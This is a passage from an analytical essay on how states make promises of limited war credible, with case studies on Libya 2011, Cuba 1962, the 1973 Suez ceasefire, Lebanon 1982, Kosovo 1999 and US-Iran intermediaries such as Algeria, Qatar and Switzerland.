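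British officials could argue that they had kept their word, because the 2003 deal was about weapons and the 2011 war was about attacks on civilians. But an assurance limited to weapons is narrow, because a ruler who gives up a weapons program cares much more about whether he will be attacked than about why. Libya was years away from a bomb in 2003, so keeping the program might not have saved Qaddafi. Even so, North Korea's government said in March 2011 that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to prepare the way for invasion.

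### How protecting civilians became the fall of the government

The Council met on the evening of 17 March 2011, as Qaddafi's forces were closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. France's foreign minister, Alain Juppé, told the members that they might have only hours left to act. In its memorandum to the UK Parliament, the Foreign Office cited the coming assault as a reason Britain decided to shape the resolution.

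Several Security Council members noticed that the limits were vague. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that nobody had answered questions about who would enforce the resolution and what limits the engagement would have. China's questions also went unanswered. India didn't know who would carry out the measures, and Brazil thought they went beyond the no-fly zone the Arab League had requested.

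The speeches at the meeting also pointed to different aims. The American ambassador, Susan Rice, said the purpose was to protect civilians and that Libyans should decide their own future. Britain, Colombia and Lebanon said the Libyan government had lost its legitimacy. Germany's ambassador, explaining why he had abstained, said the Council meant to tell Qaddafi and his associates that "their time is over". Anyone in Tripoli following the meeting would have had good reason to doubt that the attack would stop at protecting civilians.

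The coalition's bombing began on 19 March and halted the advance of Qaddafi's forces on Benghazi within days. The coalition could have stopped there if its only purpose had been to save the city, but those forces were also shelling Misrata, farther west, and could have returned to Benghazi once the aircraft left. Lord Richards, then head of Britain's armed forces, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that protecting civilians "morphed almost ineluctably" into confronting the government, because people realized that the first almost certainly required the second.

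In mid-April, the American, British and French leaders wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Qaddafi by force. They also wrote that they couldn't imagine a future for Libya with him in power, and that NATO should continue its operations while he remained. Qaddafi now had little reason to pull his troops back, since doing so would not end the bombing. He accepted an African Union ceasefire plan that month, but the rebels rejected it because it left him in office.

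British members of parliament who investigated the war reported in September 2016 that the threat to civilians had been overstated and that a limited intervention had drifted into an "opportunist policy of regime change", according to Middle East Eye's *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention*. The government replied that its objective had always been "to protect civilians and to promote stability in Libya", and that its thinking moved on to regime change only in June 2011. Wired-Gov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016) compares this reply with Prime Minister David Cameron's statement in April 2011 that the international community sought "a future without Gaddafi".

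The committee and the government disagreed less than the headlines suggested. The committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, accepted that British policy was at first driven by a desire to protect civilians, and the government accepted that its aims had widened during the campaign. They disagreed about whether this took one month or three.

### Did the text allow it?

There is a serious argument that the attackers stayed within resolution 1973. It allowed "all necessary measures" to protect people under *threat* of attack, which includes attacks that haven't happened yet. If the threat came from Qaddafi's army and its commanders, destroying that army was a way to remove the threat. The drafters ruled out an occupation and could have ruled out the government's fall too, but they didn't. Russia and China had seen that the limits were missing and still let the resolution pass.

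The argument is weaker for the last months of the war. By September the rebels were besieging Sirte, Qaddafi's home town, and NATO was bombing the forces defending it. It is hard to see how the bombing protected the civilians inside. The resolution also demanded an immediate ceasefire and called for greater efforts to find a political solution, which suggests that the Council did not intend one side to win.

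The attackers in Libya were accused of breaking their mandate to protect civilians, and they replied that they had followed it. A future target should find the reply more worrying than the accusation. If they broke the mandate, a more scrupulous attacker might keep the next one. But if they followed it, a mandate to protect civilians does not assure a government that it will survive, however carefully the attacker behaves.

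### Syria and the cost of losing trust

On 4 October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a European resolution on Syria, where the government of Bashar al-Assad was killing protesters. The draft threatened sanctions and didn't authorize force. IDSA's *Reading the Veto on Syria* notes that the same two countries had allowed a much stronger resolution on Libya to pass seven months earlier.

Churkin told the Council that Syria could not be considered "separately from the Libyan experience" (Hauben, 2011). According to The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria* (2011), Russia had asked for a provision excluding foreign military interference, and the sponsors had refused. President Dmitry Medvedev took this to mean that they had not ruled out "a repetition of the Libyan scenario". The sponsors had said in private, according to Medvedev, that Syria was not Libya, but after the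 Libyan intervention Russia wanted that assurance in writing.

Russia had other motives for the veto. Syria was an ally that bought Russian weapons and hosted a Russian naval facility, and Churkin warned the United Nations that Assad's fall could destabilize the region. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *China/Russia Veto A Victory For ‘Impunity, Inaction And Injustice’* (2011) blamed the veto on "sectional political interests and convenient alliances". Libya may have given Russia a respectable reason for a veto it wanted to cast anyway.

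South Africa's vote is better evidence that the Libya intervention changed minds, because South Africa had no comparable stake in Assad. It had voted for resolution 1973, but it joined Brazil, India and Lebanon in abstaining on Syria, according to Security Council Report's *S/PV.6627*. Russia and China vetoed two more resolutions on Syria in 2012.

These vetoes on Syria were at least partly a penalty for what had happened in Libya, but they were a poor guarantee for a target. They came after Tripoli had fallen, and they harmed Syrian civilians far more than they harmed Britain, France or the United States. An attacker deciding in March whether to go further in Libya could hardly have given much weight to the risk of losing a vote about another country in October.

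### Why one limit held longer

In Kuwait, everyone could see when the main purpose had been achieved, because the purpose was to get the Iraqi army out. The aim of protecting civilians in Libya had no such clear endpoint. As long as Qaddafi had an army, someone could say that he still threatened civilians, and he could prove otherwise only by giving up power.

Going further also took much less effort in Libya than it would have in Iraq. Taking Baghdad would have required a large American army and probably a long occupation, while Libyan rebels took Tripoli with help from NATO aircraft that were already overhead. The firmest limit in resolution 1973 was the ban on an occupation force, which hardly constrained the attackers because they had no wish to occupy the country.

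Saddam also faced rebels, as Shia and Kurdish uprisings spread across Iraq in March 1991 after Bush had publicly encouraged Iraqis to overthrow him. Bush and Scowcroft insist that they never promised to help, and American forces stood by while Saddam's troops killed tens of thousands of people. Keeping the war limited meant accepting those killings. Such restraint is much harder to defend under a mandate to protect civilians, because protecting them is the reason for the war.

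The coalition's Arab partners favored a limited war in 1991 but a wider one in 2011. In 1991, the United States needed bases and money from governments that didn't want it to occupy Iraq. In 2011, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the air campaign and armed the rebels. Russia and China most wanted to keep the Libyan campaign limited, but the attackers needed nothing from them after the Security Council vote.

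Russia and China could have used their vetoes in March 2011 to bargain for a clear end point. The resolution might have named the cities from which Qaddafi had to withdraw, sent observers to confirm the withdrawal, and ended the authority to bomb once they confirmed it. France, Britain and the United States might have refused these terms because Benghazi was about to fall. But the vote was the last time they needed Russian and Chinese consent.

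## Cases of allies and patrons: Cuba, the 1973 war, Lebanon and Kosovo

Unlike Russia and China after the vote on Libya, an ally that supplies an attacker with ammunition or airfields can withdraw that support at any point in a war. The target's patron can also threaten to join the war at any point, but this is much riskier because it may have to fight. Both kinds of restraint often operate together, so it is hard to tell which one stopped the attacker.

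| Case | Attacker | Target | Who could withhold support from the attacker | Who might retaliate for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | United States | Cuba | Nobody with much leverage | Soviet Union |
| Suez Canal, 1973 | Israel | Egypt | United States | Soviet Union |
| Lebanon, 1982 | Israel | Syria and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) | United States | Soviet Union, for Syria only |
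| Kosovo, 1999 | NATO | Yugoslavia | NATO's own members | Russia, in theory |

Egypt and Syria started the 1973 war, but by its last week Israel was the side deciding how far to go.

### Cuba: a promise made to the patron

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb the island and prepare to invade. Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, had good reason to expect an invasion, because the United States had sponsored one by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs 18 months earlier. President Kennedy instead ordered the navy to stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba, and within a week he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had a deal. The Soviet Union would remove the missiles, and the United States would end the blockade and not invade. Kennedy's brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States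 would remove its missiles from Turkey a few months later.

On 24 October, U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, had suggested trading the missiles for a promise not to invade Cuba. According to *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009), nobody took up the idea at first. Two days later Thant pressed it on the US ambassador to the UN and on Secretary of State Dean Rusk, and that evening Washington received a letter from Khrushchev proposing much the same thing. The historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow suspect that a Soviet official had given Thant the idea. Either way, Thant made it easier for both governments to back down. Khrushchev could turn his ships around at the UN's request instead of the US Navy's. Kennedy had a plan to have Thant propose the Turkish trade as if it were Thant's own idea, but never needed it. But Thant couldn't have stopped an invasion, so his involvement gave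 Castro little reason to trust the American promise.

In his letter of 27 October, Kennedy also made his assurances against an invasion conditional on UN arrangements to make sure that the weapons left Cuba and stayed out. Castro refused to allow any inspection on Cuban soil. Thant flew to Havana to persuade him and found him "extremely bitter" that Khrushchev had settled without consulting him, according to the State Department's *Telegram 1585 from USUN, November 1*.

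Castro reasonably objected to being inspected. In *Cable from Dutch Embassy, Havana*, Boissevain (1962) summarized his argument for the Dutch government that if the UN could accept the American promise on trust, it could accept the Soviet one on trust too. Thant then proposed that the UN verify both promises. Officials in Washington refused. The State Department's *Telegram 1288 to USUN, November 16* called safeguards against an American invasion "a mare's nest", since nobody could say what inspectors would look at, or where. At a White House meeting the same day, Robert Kennedy doubted that the administration could persuade Americans to accept inspections in Florida.

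The telegram also described a UN presence in Cuba as the best assurance against invasion. Castro kept the UN inspectors out, but they might have protected him better than anything Kennedy signed, because an invading army would have had to avoid them.

Kennedy used the refusal to keep open the option of invading Cuba. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, he told his advisers on 21 November that he wanted to reserve the right to invade if Cuba fell into civil war, supported guerrillas elsewhere in Latin America or took back offensive weapons. He told Khrushchev only that there need be no fear of invasion "while matters take their present favorable course". The State Department's *Summary Record of the 26th Meeting of the Executive Committee* shows that he had privately expected the American position to cover only the next two years. At the same meeting, Rusk said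 that a promise with all the necessary conditions attached sounded as if the United States were ready to invade. Deseret News' *Documents show JFK retreated from his pledge not to invade Cuba* reports that Soviet diplomats complained that the Americans wanted a "free hand". The two governments never agreed on a formal text.

Khrushchev seems to have trusted the promise more than Castro did. In a December letter to Kennedy, later published by the State Department, he wrote that he had removed the missiles in reliance on it. He also saw that the promise was weak, because the Soviet Union had already carried out its half of the deal publicly while the Americans would have to keep theirs indefinitely. He could only hope that the promise would outlast Kennedy's presidency. Castro told the Soviet envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, that Cubans would resist an attack whatever Moscow did, according to the Wilson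 Center's *Conversation between the Secretariat and Mikoyan*.

During the crisis, Kennedy held back from attacking Cuba partly because he expected the Soviets to retaliate against West Berlin, which their forces surrounded. Once the missiles had gone, he had much less reason to attack. The US remained hostile to Castro, and the CIA kept up covert operations in 1963, though its plan that June assumed that there would be no invasion. Khrushchev had also asked Kennedy to restrain others from attacking Cuba. The administration discouraged exile raids from US territory but had less control over raids from elsewhere.

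### Why the promise lasted, and where it stands in 2026

In August 1970 the Soviets asked Washington to confirm the understanding on Cuba. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, reviewed the letters and told Nixon that the two governments had "never formally buttoned down" the deal. The following month, the United States accused the Soviets of building a submarine base at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's south coast. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger describes telling the Soviet ambassador that putting missiles on submarines there would defeat the purpose of removing them from land. Moscow replied that it would keep to the understanding if Washington did. Each government had something to lose if the other abandoned the deal, which helps explain how it survived without a signed text.

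Cuba's ties to the Soviet Union didn't make it safe from American attack. In 1976, after Castro had sent troops to Angola, Kissinger told President Ford, "I think we are going to have to smash Castro", according to History News Network's *Kissinger Considered Attack on Cuba Following Angola Incursion*. CounterVortex's *Cuba* recounts that his planners warned that any situation serious enough to justify an attack should also justify preparing for general war. Ford lost that year's election, and the government shelved the plans.

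Fear of Moscow also can't explain why the American promise not to invade Cuba held for more than 30 years after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. An invasion would have been bloody, and most presidents had too little reason to attempt one when Cuba had no nuclear missiles. Soviet protection mattered most while the United States had a strong motive to attack.

That motive grew stronger in 2026. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Washington cut off Cuba's Venezuelan oil and threatened tariffs on other suppliers. *Is the United States on the Verge of Military Intervention in Cuba* (LeoGrande and Kornbluh, 2026) reports that in May, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Raúl Castro, Fidel's brother and successor, and the CIA's director delivered an ultimatum in Havana. President Trump said that previous presidents had considered doing something about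 Cuba and that "it looks like I'll be the one that does it", according to Michigan Public's *Rubio doubtful of diplomacy with Cuba as Trump raises new threat* (2026).

In September Trump predicted a deal and doubted that he would need the military (Jamaica Observer, *Trump rules out military action on Cuba*, 2026). Four weeks later he suggested that warships returning from the Iran war could stop at Cuba (PBS News, *Trump at GOP rally in Florida revives idea of military intervention*, 2026). Averre (2026) reported in *Trump’s Cuban Revolution is stuck in limbo* that in early November the Cuban government was still firmly in power and the United States had not invaded. An analyst he interviewed thought that the Iran war had drawn away military forces and made another war politically riskier.

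Russia, Cuba's old patron, has done little. It delivered one shipment of oil in March, but a second reportedly turned back. CSIS's *The Next Caribbean Crisis?* judges that Russia, Iran and China are "not in a position to intervene". The paper considers an invasion the least likely outcome, because it would take at least 100,000 troops, but treats air strikes and a raid to seize Cuba's leaders as real possibilities.

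Those options would expose an old ambiguity in the deal. Kennedy's letter offered assurances against "an invasion", but Khrushchev, in accepting, thanked him for promising "no attack, no invasion". A few days of bombing would break the promise as Khrushchev restated it, but arguably not as Kennedy wrote it. American officials could also invoke the conditions Kennedy wanted, since some of them say Cuba has acquired 300 military drones.

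### October 1973: the supplier steps in

On 22 October 1973, the Security Council called for a ceasefire that Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had negotiated in Moscow. Israeli troops had crossed to the western bank of the Suez Canal and were close to cutting off Egypt's Third Army, most of which was on the eastern bank. Israel accepted the ceasefire, but fighting resumed, each side blamed the other, and Israeli troops kept advancing. By 24 October they had trapped more than 20,000 Egyptian soldiers, who depended on a supply line through Israeli positions for food and water.

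Kissinger had helped weaken his own ceasefire. He stopped in Israel on his way home from Moscow and met Prime Minister Golda Meir. According to the American record of the meeting, he said, "You won't get violent protests from Washington if something happens during the night". In his memoir *Years of Upheaval*, he admits he may have emboldened the Israelis by saying he would understand a few hours' slippage.

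Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, asked Nixon on 23 October to make Israel observe the ceasefire, by force if necessary. The next day he asked both superpowers to send troops. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then wrote to Nixon that the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone if the United States would not act jointly. Soviet airborne divisions were already on alert. The Americans put their forces, including nuclear forces, on a higher alert that night. On 25 October Sadat accepted a UN force without American or Soviet troops, and the immediate danger passed.

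The Third Army was still trapped. On the evening of 26 October, Kissinger told Israel's ambassador that destroying it was "an option that does not exist". He said that if Israel didn't agree by the next morning to let non-military supplies through, the United States would support enforcement of the ceasefire at the UN. Before the deadline, Sadat offered direct talks between Egyptian and Israeli officers if a supply convoy could pass. Israel, which had long wanted direct talks with Egypt, agreed.

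Israel had little room to refuse the Americans. The US Air Force had been flying in tanks, ammunition and other equipment since 14 October, and it delivered about 22,000 tons before the airlift ended a month later. Meir said afterwards that Israel had only one country to turn to and sometimes had to give in to that country even when it shouldn't.

The order of events suggests that American pressure did more than the Soviet threat to save the Third Army. Kissinger issued his ultimatum a day after the superpower crisis had eased. He also hoped to draw Egypt away from Moscow, and could hardly do that if American weapons destroyed its army. But Brezhnev's letter had shown him how dangerous another Israeli advance could be. A patron's threat can therefore restrain an attacker by alarming its supplier, even if the attacker itself is not afraid.

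Sadat's appeal to Nixon is unusually good evidence of what a target believed. The United States was resupplying the army he had been fighting, yet he still thought Washington was the government that could stop it. He also learned that Washington would protect both sides. According to his memoir *In Search of Identity*, he told Kissinger that December that he could wipe out the Israeli force west of the canal, and Kissinger answered that the Pentagon would strike Egypt if he tried. In January 1974 Israel agreed to withdraw that force, and the Third Army got its supply lines back.

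### Lebanon: a supplier vouches for its ally

Israel invaded Lebanon on 6 June 1982 and said it wanted only to push PLO artillery 40 kilometers from its border. Syria had troops in Lebanon and needed to know whether it was also a target. Prime Minister Menachem Begin gave the American envoy Philip Habib a message for Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, saying that Israel did not want war with Syria. On 9 June, while Habib was in Damascus with the message, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Syria's anti-aircraft missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley.

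Begin may have meant the message when he sent it, since his cabinet approved the attack on the missiles only that morning. But his defense minister, Ariel Sharon, had long favored a much larger war that would reach Beirut, and historians still argue about how much of that plan Begin understood. Habib couldn't have settled the question for Assad, because he knew only what the Israelis had told him.

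Assad had tried to limit the fighting with Israel in the first days. He may have hoped the 40-kilometer limit was real, but his air force was much weaker than Israel's, so he had reason to be careful either way. Brezhnev complained to President Reagan about the attack, Reagan pressed Begin for a ceasefire, and Israel and Syria accepted one on 11 June. The PLO had no patron willing to fight for it. Within days, Israeli troops had surrounded its fighters in west Beirut, about twice as far from the border as the stated limit.

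The United States influenced Israel during the siege, but not consistently. In July, Reagan suspended deliveries of cluster munitions to Israel, which still had plenty of other weapons. On 12 August, when Habib had nearly finished negotiating the PLO's departure, Israel bombed west Beirut for hours. According to Reagan's diary, he told Begin by telephone that their countries' whole future relationship was in danger, and Begin called back 20 minutes later to say he had ordered an end to the bombing. The Israeli cabinet had also turned against the bombing that day and taken away Sharon's power to order air strikes on his own, so Reagan was not solely responsible for ending it.

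The PLO worried about the Palestinian civilians its fighters would leave behind. The departure plan of 20 August promised that the United States would guarantee their safety "on the basis of assurances received from the Government of Israel" and from certain Lebanese groups. The United States was thus vouching for Israel, an ally it supplied, and for militias it barely controlled. In *Under Siege*, which draws on PLO records, the historian Rashid Khalidi shows that PLO leaders pressed hard for such guarantees and wanted foreign troops to stay after the evacuation. They had limited confidence in the guarantees they got, but accepted them because they were under siege and their Lebanese allies wanted them to leave.

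About 800 US Marines landed on 25 August as part of a force with French and Italian troops. The plan allowed the force to stay up to 30 days, but the Marines left on 10 September, and the others soon followed. On 14 September a bomb killed Bashir Gemayel, Lebanon's president-elect and the leader of the Phalangist militia. Israeli troops moved into west Beirut the next day, despite Israel's earlier assurances to Washington that they would stay out. On 16 September the Israeli army let Phalangist fighters into the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps to look for armed Palestinians. Over the next two days the fighters killed at least 700 people, by an Israeli intelligence estimate. Other estimates are several times higher.

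Israeli records that the historian Seth Anziska published in 2012 show how little influence the American guarantee had at that moment. On 17 September the American envoy Morris Draper, apparently unaware of the killing, told Sharon that Israel should leave west Beirut. Sharon insisted that thousands of "terrorists" remained there, and Draper accepted a delay. Israel's official inquiry, the Kahan Commission, found the Phalangists directly responsible for the massacre and Israeli leaders indirectly responsible. It said that Sharon had ignored the danger of revenge.

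The United States had shown in 1973 that it had enough leverage over Israel to be a good guarantor. But in Beirut it promised to protect Palestinian civilians, whose fate mattered much less to American interests than a nuclear crisis did, and it relied on others' assurances about their safety. The guarantee depended on the Marines' presence and on Gemayel, so it failed after the Marines left and he was killed, without anyone in Washington deciding to break it. Reagan sent the Marines back after the Sabra and Shatila massacre, and in October 1983 a suicide bomber killed 241 American servicemen at their Beirut barracks. The Marines ashore withdrew four months later.

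### Kosovo: allies with a veto over targets

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to make President Slobodan Milošević end his campaign against the Albanian majority in the Serbian province of Kosovo. NATO had no Security Council mandate, because Russia and China would have vetoed one. Two days later the Council voted 12 to 3 against a Russian demand to stop the bombing, and Chu notes that even several non-Western members declined to condemn it. NATO's 19 members had to agree on how to fight.

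NATO's member governments first approved attacks on air defenses, then on Yugoslav forces in and around Kosovo. They never formally approved a planned third phase against targets throughout the country, but they let the alliance's secretary-general, Javier Solana, widen the campaign step by step in consultation with the main allies. Wesley Clark, the American general in command, describes in *Waging Modern War* how he had to clear sensitive targets with Washington and other capitals. France objected to attacking bridges in Belgrade and many targets in Montenegro, Serbia's smaller partner in Yugoslavia. Britain could refuse targets for American bombers that flew from its bases.

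The vetoes spared some targets, and President Jacques Chirac of France later took credit for the Belgrade bridges that were still standing. Michael Short, the American general who ran the air campaign, complained to the US Senate that he would have struck the capital much harder from the first night. But allied caution mostly delayed the escalation. NATO hit government ministries in Belgrade in early April, the state television headquarters later that month and the electricity grid in May, and the number of aircraft more than doubled. As the weeks passed without a settlement, the allies came to fear failure more than escalation. The United States also ran some missions, such as those by stealth bombers, under separate national orders, so its allies had less say over them.

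The allies' refusal to consider a ground war was a firmer limit, much as the Arab members of the 1991 coalition had limited what the United States could do on the ground. President Clinton said on the first night of the bombing that he did not intend to send troops into Kosovo to fight, and the German government opposed an invasion throughout. By late May, though, Clinton was reconsidering, and NATO was enlarging its force in Macedonia.

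These disagreements don't seem to have reassured Milošević that NATO's aims were limited. Stephen Hosmer's 2001 RAND study, *The Conflict over Kosovo*, concludes that Milošević held out at first because he hoped the alliance would split and Russia would help him. An ally's veto can encourage a target to keep fighting, even though it can also give the target a reason to trust the attacker.

By June, Milošević had reason to believe both NATO's threat and its promise to stop. Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy, and Martti Ahtisaari, Finland's president, agreed on terms with the Americans and took them to Belgrade on 2 June. All Yugoslav forces would leave Kosovo, and an international force with NATO at its core would enter. When Milošević asked whether he could change anything, Ahtisaari said no. Milošević could see from Russia's support for the terms that no help was coming. Hosmer concludes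 that he gave in mainly because he expected far heavier bombing if he refused, and that fear of an invasion added to the pressure.

The terms also made concessions to Milošević. Before the war, NATO had demanded free movement through all of Yugoslavia and a process that might have led to Kosovo's independence after three years. The new terms dropped the first demand, put Kosovo under UN administration and set no deadline for settling its status. Milošević accepted on 3 June. NATO suspended the bombing a week later, once his troops had begun to leave, and never resumed it. His compliance stopped the attack, and the allies had no wish to march on Belgrade. An international tribunal had indicted him for war crimes in May, but he stayed in power for more than a year. In September 2000 he lost an election to an opposition that Western governments had helped to fund, and mass protests forced him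 to resign in October.

### What became of resolution 1244

The Security Council wrote the settlement into resolution 1244 on 10 June 1999. The Council reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity and promised Kosovo "substantial autonomy" within the country. It also allowed an agreed number of Yugoslav and Serbian personnel to return for tasks such as guarding religious sites and border crossings. An annex put the number at "hundreds, not thousands".

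Russia tried to become a guarantor by sending troops to Kosovo. On 12 June, about 200 Russian soldiers drove in from Bosnia and occupied the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO troops arrived. Russia wanted to fly in reinforcements, but Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria refused to let its aircraft cross their territory. The soldiers at the airport soon depended on NATO's British troops for food and water. Russia later joined the international force without a sector of its own, and it withdrew its troops in 2003.

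The political promise lasted less than nine years. In 2007 Ahtisaari, by then the UN's envoy on Kosovo's future, recommended independence under international supervision. Russia blocked the plan in the Security Council, but Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, and the United States, Britain and France recognized it within days. The International Court of Justice advised in 2010 that the declaration had not violated resolution 1244, because the resolution did not settle Kosovo's final status. Russia could veto any attempt to replace the resolution, but this did not return Kosovo to Serbian control.

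The clause about returning personnel never took effect either. In December 2022 Serbia asked the NATO-led force in Kosovo to let up to 1,000 Serbian soldiers and police return under the resolution. The force refused the next month, saying there was no need for them.

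## Cases of intermediaries: Algeria, Switzerland, Oman, Qatar and Russia

The United States and Iran have had no diplomatic relations since April 1980, and they have relied on Algeria, Switzerland, Oman and Qatar to carry messages, host talks or hold money. None of the four could have stopped an American attack. Their channels worked well when both governments already wanted the same limit, but did much less when one government wanted to go further or later changed its mind.

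### Algiers: money in escrow and a promise on paper

Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and Iran held 52 Americans until January 1981. The United States froze Iran's assets, banned most trade and attempted a rescue, which failed. Iran wanted its money back and a promise that the United States would stay out of its affairs, since the CIA had helped overthrow an Iranian prime minister in 1953. Neither government was willing to go first, because the other might not release the hostages or return the money afterward.

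Algerian diplomats carried proposals between Washington and Tehran, and the Government of Algeria (1981) issued the final terms as its own declaration, to which both sides formally agreed. The United States first moved Iranian gold, deposits and securities into escrow, where a third party holds assets until an agreed condition is met. The assets went into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), an arbitration court in The Hague that the deal created. Algeria would release the assets once it certified that all 52 Americans had safely left Iran.

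Until then, either government could pull out on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice, Algeria would still release the money if the hostages got out within the 72 hours, and would otherwise return it to the United States. On 20 January 1981 the account received nearly $8 billion, and the hostages flew out of Tehran the same day. Most of the money went to repay or secure Iran's debts to banks, and Iran got about $2.9 billion.

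Algeria carried the messages, witnessed the release and controlled the payment, so neither side had to trust the other for more than a few hours. The arrangements for later payments were less reliable. The deal set aside up to $1 billion of Iran's money to pay American claims, and Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Papers from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2021) show that the United States filed a claim over this requirement in 1993. In 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had been in breach since 1992. Still, by then Americans had collected more than $2 billion through the tribunal.

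In the declaration's first commitment, the United States pledged that its policy was and would be "not to intervene, directly or indirectly, politically or militarily, in Iran's internal affairs". Iran had asked for a stronger promise. When Iran later brought a case against it, the United States said in its defense that Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, had demanded a guarantee, and that Iran's last formal proposal was a direct pledge "not to intervene, from now on". The American negotiator, Warren Christopher, refused any express limit on future action and would agree only to a statement of policy. The United States had an interest in giving this account, but the declaration's final wording fits it.

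Iran did have a legal remedy, because either side could take a dispute over any part of the declaration to the tribunal. Iran filed a claim in 1996 over American sanctions and alleged covert operations. The United States replied that the pledge was a political commitment with no legal force, and that in any case it didn't cover economic measures or Iran's conduct abroad. Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34* notes that the case is still pending after 30 years, and that Iran has reportedly filed another over American military operations since early 2025. Aceris Law's *Could Iran Bring the U.S. to Arbitration Over Its Iran Strikes?* (2026) argues that the arbitration clause suggests the pledge was meant to be binding, but doubts that Iran could enforce an award, because a third country's courts would have to seize American property.

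Iran's government may never have counted on the pledge. The United States said it knew of no Iranian complaint under the pledge until just before the 1996 case, although the two navies had fought in the Gulf in the 1980s. In April 1988, American forces sank or badly damaged half of Iran's operational fleet, according to Crisis Group's *The Urgent Need for a U.S.-Iran Hotline* (2020).

All the money that Algeria controlled had belonged to Iran. To back its pledge in the same way, the United States would have had to deposit something of its own and agree to forfeit the deposit if it intervened. Christopher would hardly have accepted that, since he had refused even an express limit. Algeria would also have needed a date for returning the deposit, and a promise of restraint "from now on" has no end date.

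### Qatar: a custodian under American pressure

The 2023 deal that freed five American detainees in Iran also used a neutral country's banks. South Korea had owed Iran $6 billion for oil, and this money moved through Switzerland to restricted accounts in Doha. The detainees left Iran once the money had arrived. Iran could spend it only on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, with Qatar paying the suppliers and the US Treasury monitoring the payments.

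These restrictions addressed concerns in Washington that Iran would spend the money on weapons. They also meant Iran would need months or years to use the money, whereas Algeria had paid out within hours. All of it was still in Doha when Hamas attacked Israel that October, and within a week American officials told members of Congress that Qatar would not release it for the time being. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States retained the right to freeze it.

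Qatar could have insisted on paying for Iranian purchases, but its banks depend on access to dollars, and it hosts the largest American base in the region. As custodian, it could reassure the United States that Iran would not misuse the money, but it gave Iran little assurance that the United States would keep to the deal. Iran might have done better to release the detainees one at a time as suppliers delivered the goods, though Washington would probably have refused to leave some of them in prison that long.

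### What the Swiss channel carried

Switzerland has been the protecting power for the United States in Iran since 21 May 1980, according to the Swiss Embassy in Tehran's *Foreign Interests Section*. A protecting power does some of a state's diplomatic or consular work in a country with which that state has broken relations, provided everyone involved agrees. Welti (2026), in *Switzerland’s former ambassador to Iran*, traces the modern role to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and says that Switzerland represented up to 35 countries during the Second World War. Much of the work in Tehran is consular help for American citizens, but the embassy also passes messages between the two governments.

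On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike in Baghdad killed General Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the foreign operations of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Hours later, an encrypted fax from Washington reached a sealed room in the Swiss embassy. The ambassador, Markus Leitner, hand-delivered it to Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, according to The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Dawn, relying on the same report, quotes the message as "Don't escalate". Zarif called the American secretary of state a bully, but the exchange continued.

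In public, President Trump threatened to hit 52 Iranian sites, one for each hostage of 1979, and Iran's leaders promised harsh revenge. Officials in both countries described the private messages as much more measured. On 8 January Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It then sent word that it planned no further attacks, according to a *New York Times* account summarized in Baek's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*. Zarif wrote on Twitter that Iran had "concluded proportionate measures", and Trump posted "All is well!" 13 minutes later.

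Switzerland could show that a message really came from the other government and keep it private, so that neither leader had to sound tough for a domestic audience, but it couldn't know whether either government meant what it wrote. Iran's message was believable largely because Iran had given warning of the attack and no American had died. Trump was also looking for a reason to stop, and if the Swiss embassy had been closed, he might well have found one in Zarif's tweet.

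The understanding between the two governments didn't reach every missile crew. At almost the same time as Trump's post, an Iranian air-defense crew near Tehran, on alert for American retaliation, shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board.

Crisis Group warned that a diplomatic channel might be too slow to stop a clash between warships, and proposed a military hotline through a third country such as Oman. In 2016, when Iran detained ten American sailors who had drifted into its waters, Zarif and Secretary of State John Kerry spoke by phone at least five times in about ten hours, and Iran released the sailors the next morning. By 2020 the United States had put Zarif under sanctions. An adviser to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, told Crisis Group that the Americans should try to build some trust "instead of thinking about a hotline".

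A fast channel also helps little if the sender waits to use it. Iran claimed that it had given 72 hours' notice of its drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024. According to Swissinfo, the United States said it had heard only through Switzerland, once the attack was under way.

Switzerland once tried to do more than deliver messages. In May 2003 its ambassador in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, sent Washington a proposal for talks on everything in dispute, including Iran's nuclear program and its support for armed groups. He added a cover letter saying that Iran's top leaders had approved most of it. Some American officials suspected that he had written much of the proposal himself. It went through the same channel that later worked in 2020, but the Bush administration had just taken Baghdad and had little interest in a bargain with Iran. It didn't reply to Tehran and complained to the Swiss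 that Guldimann had overstepped his role.

Failures like this are probably more common than the published record suggests. Officials leaked the story of the sealed room within days of a crisis that ended well, but they have much less reason to publicize a message that the other side ignored.

### Messages before a strike: October 2024

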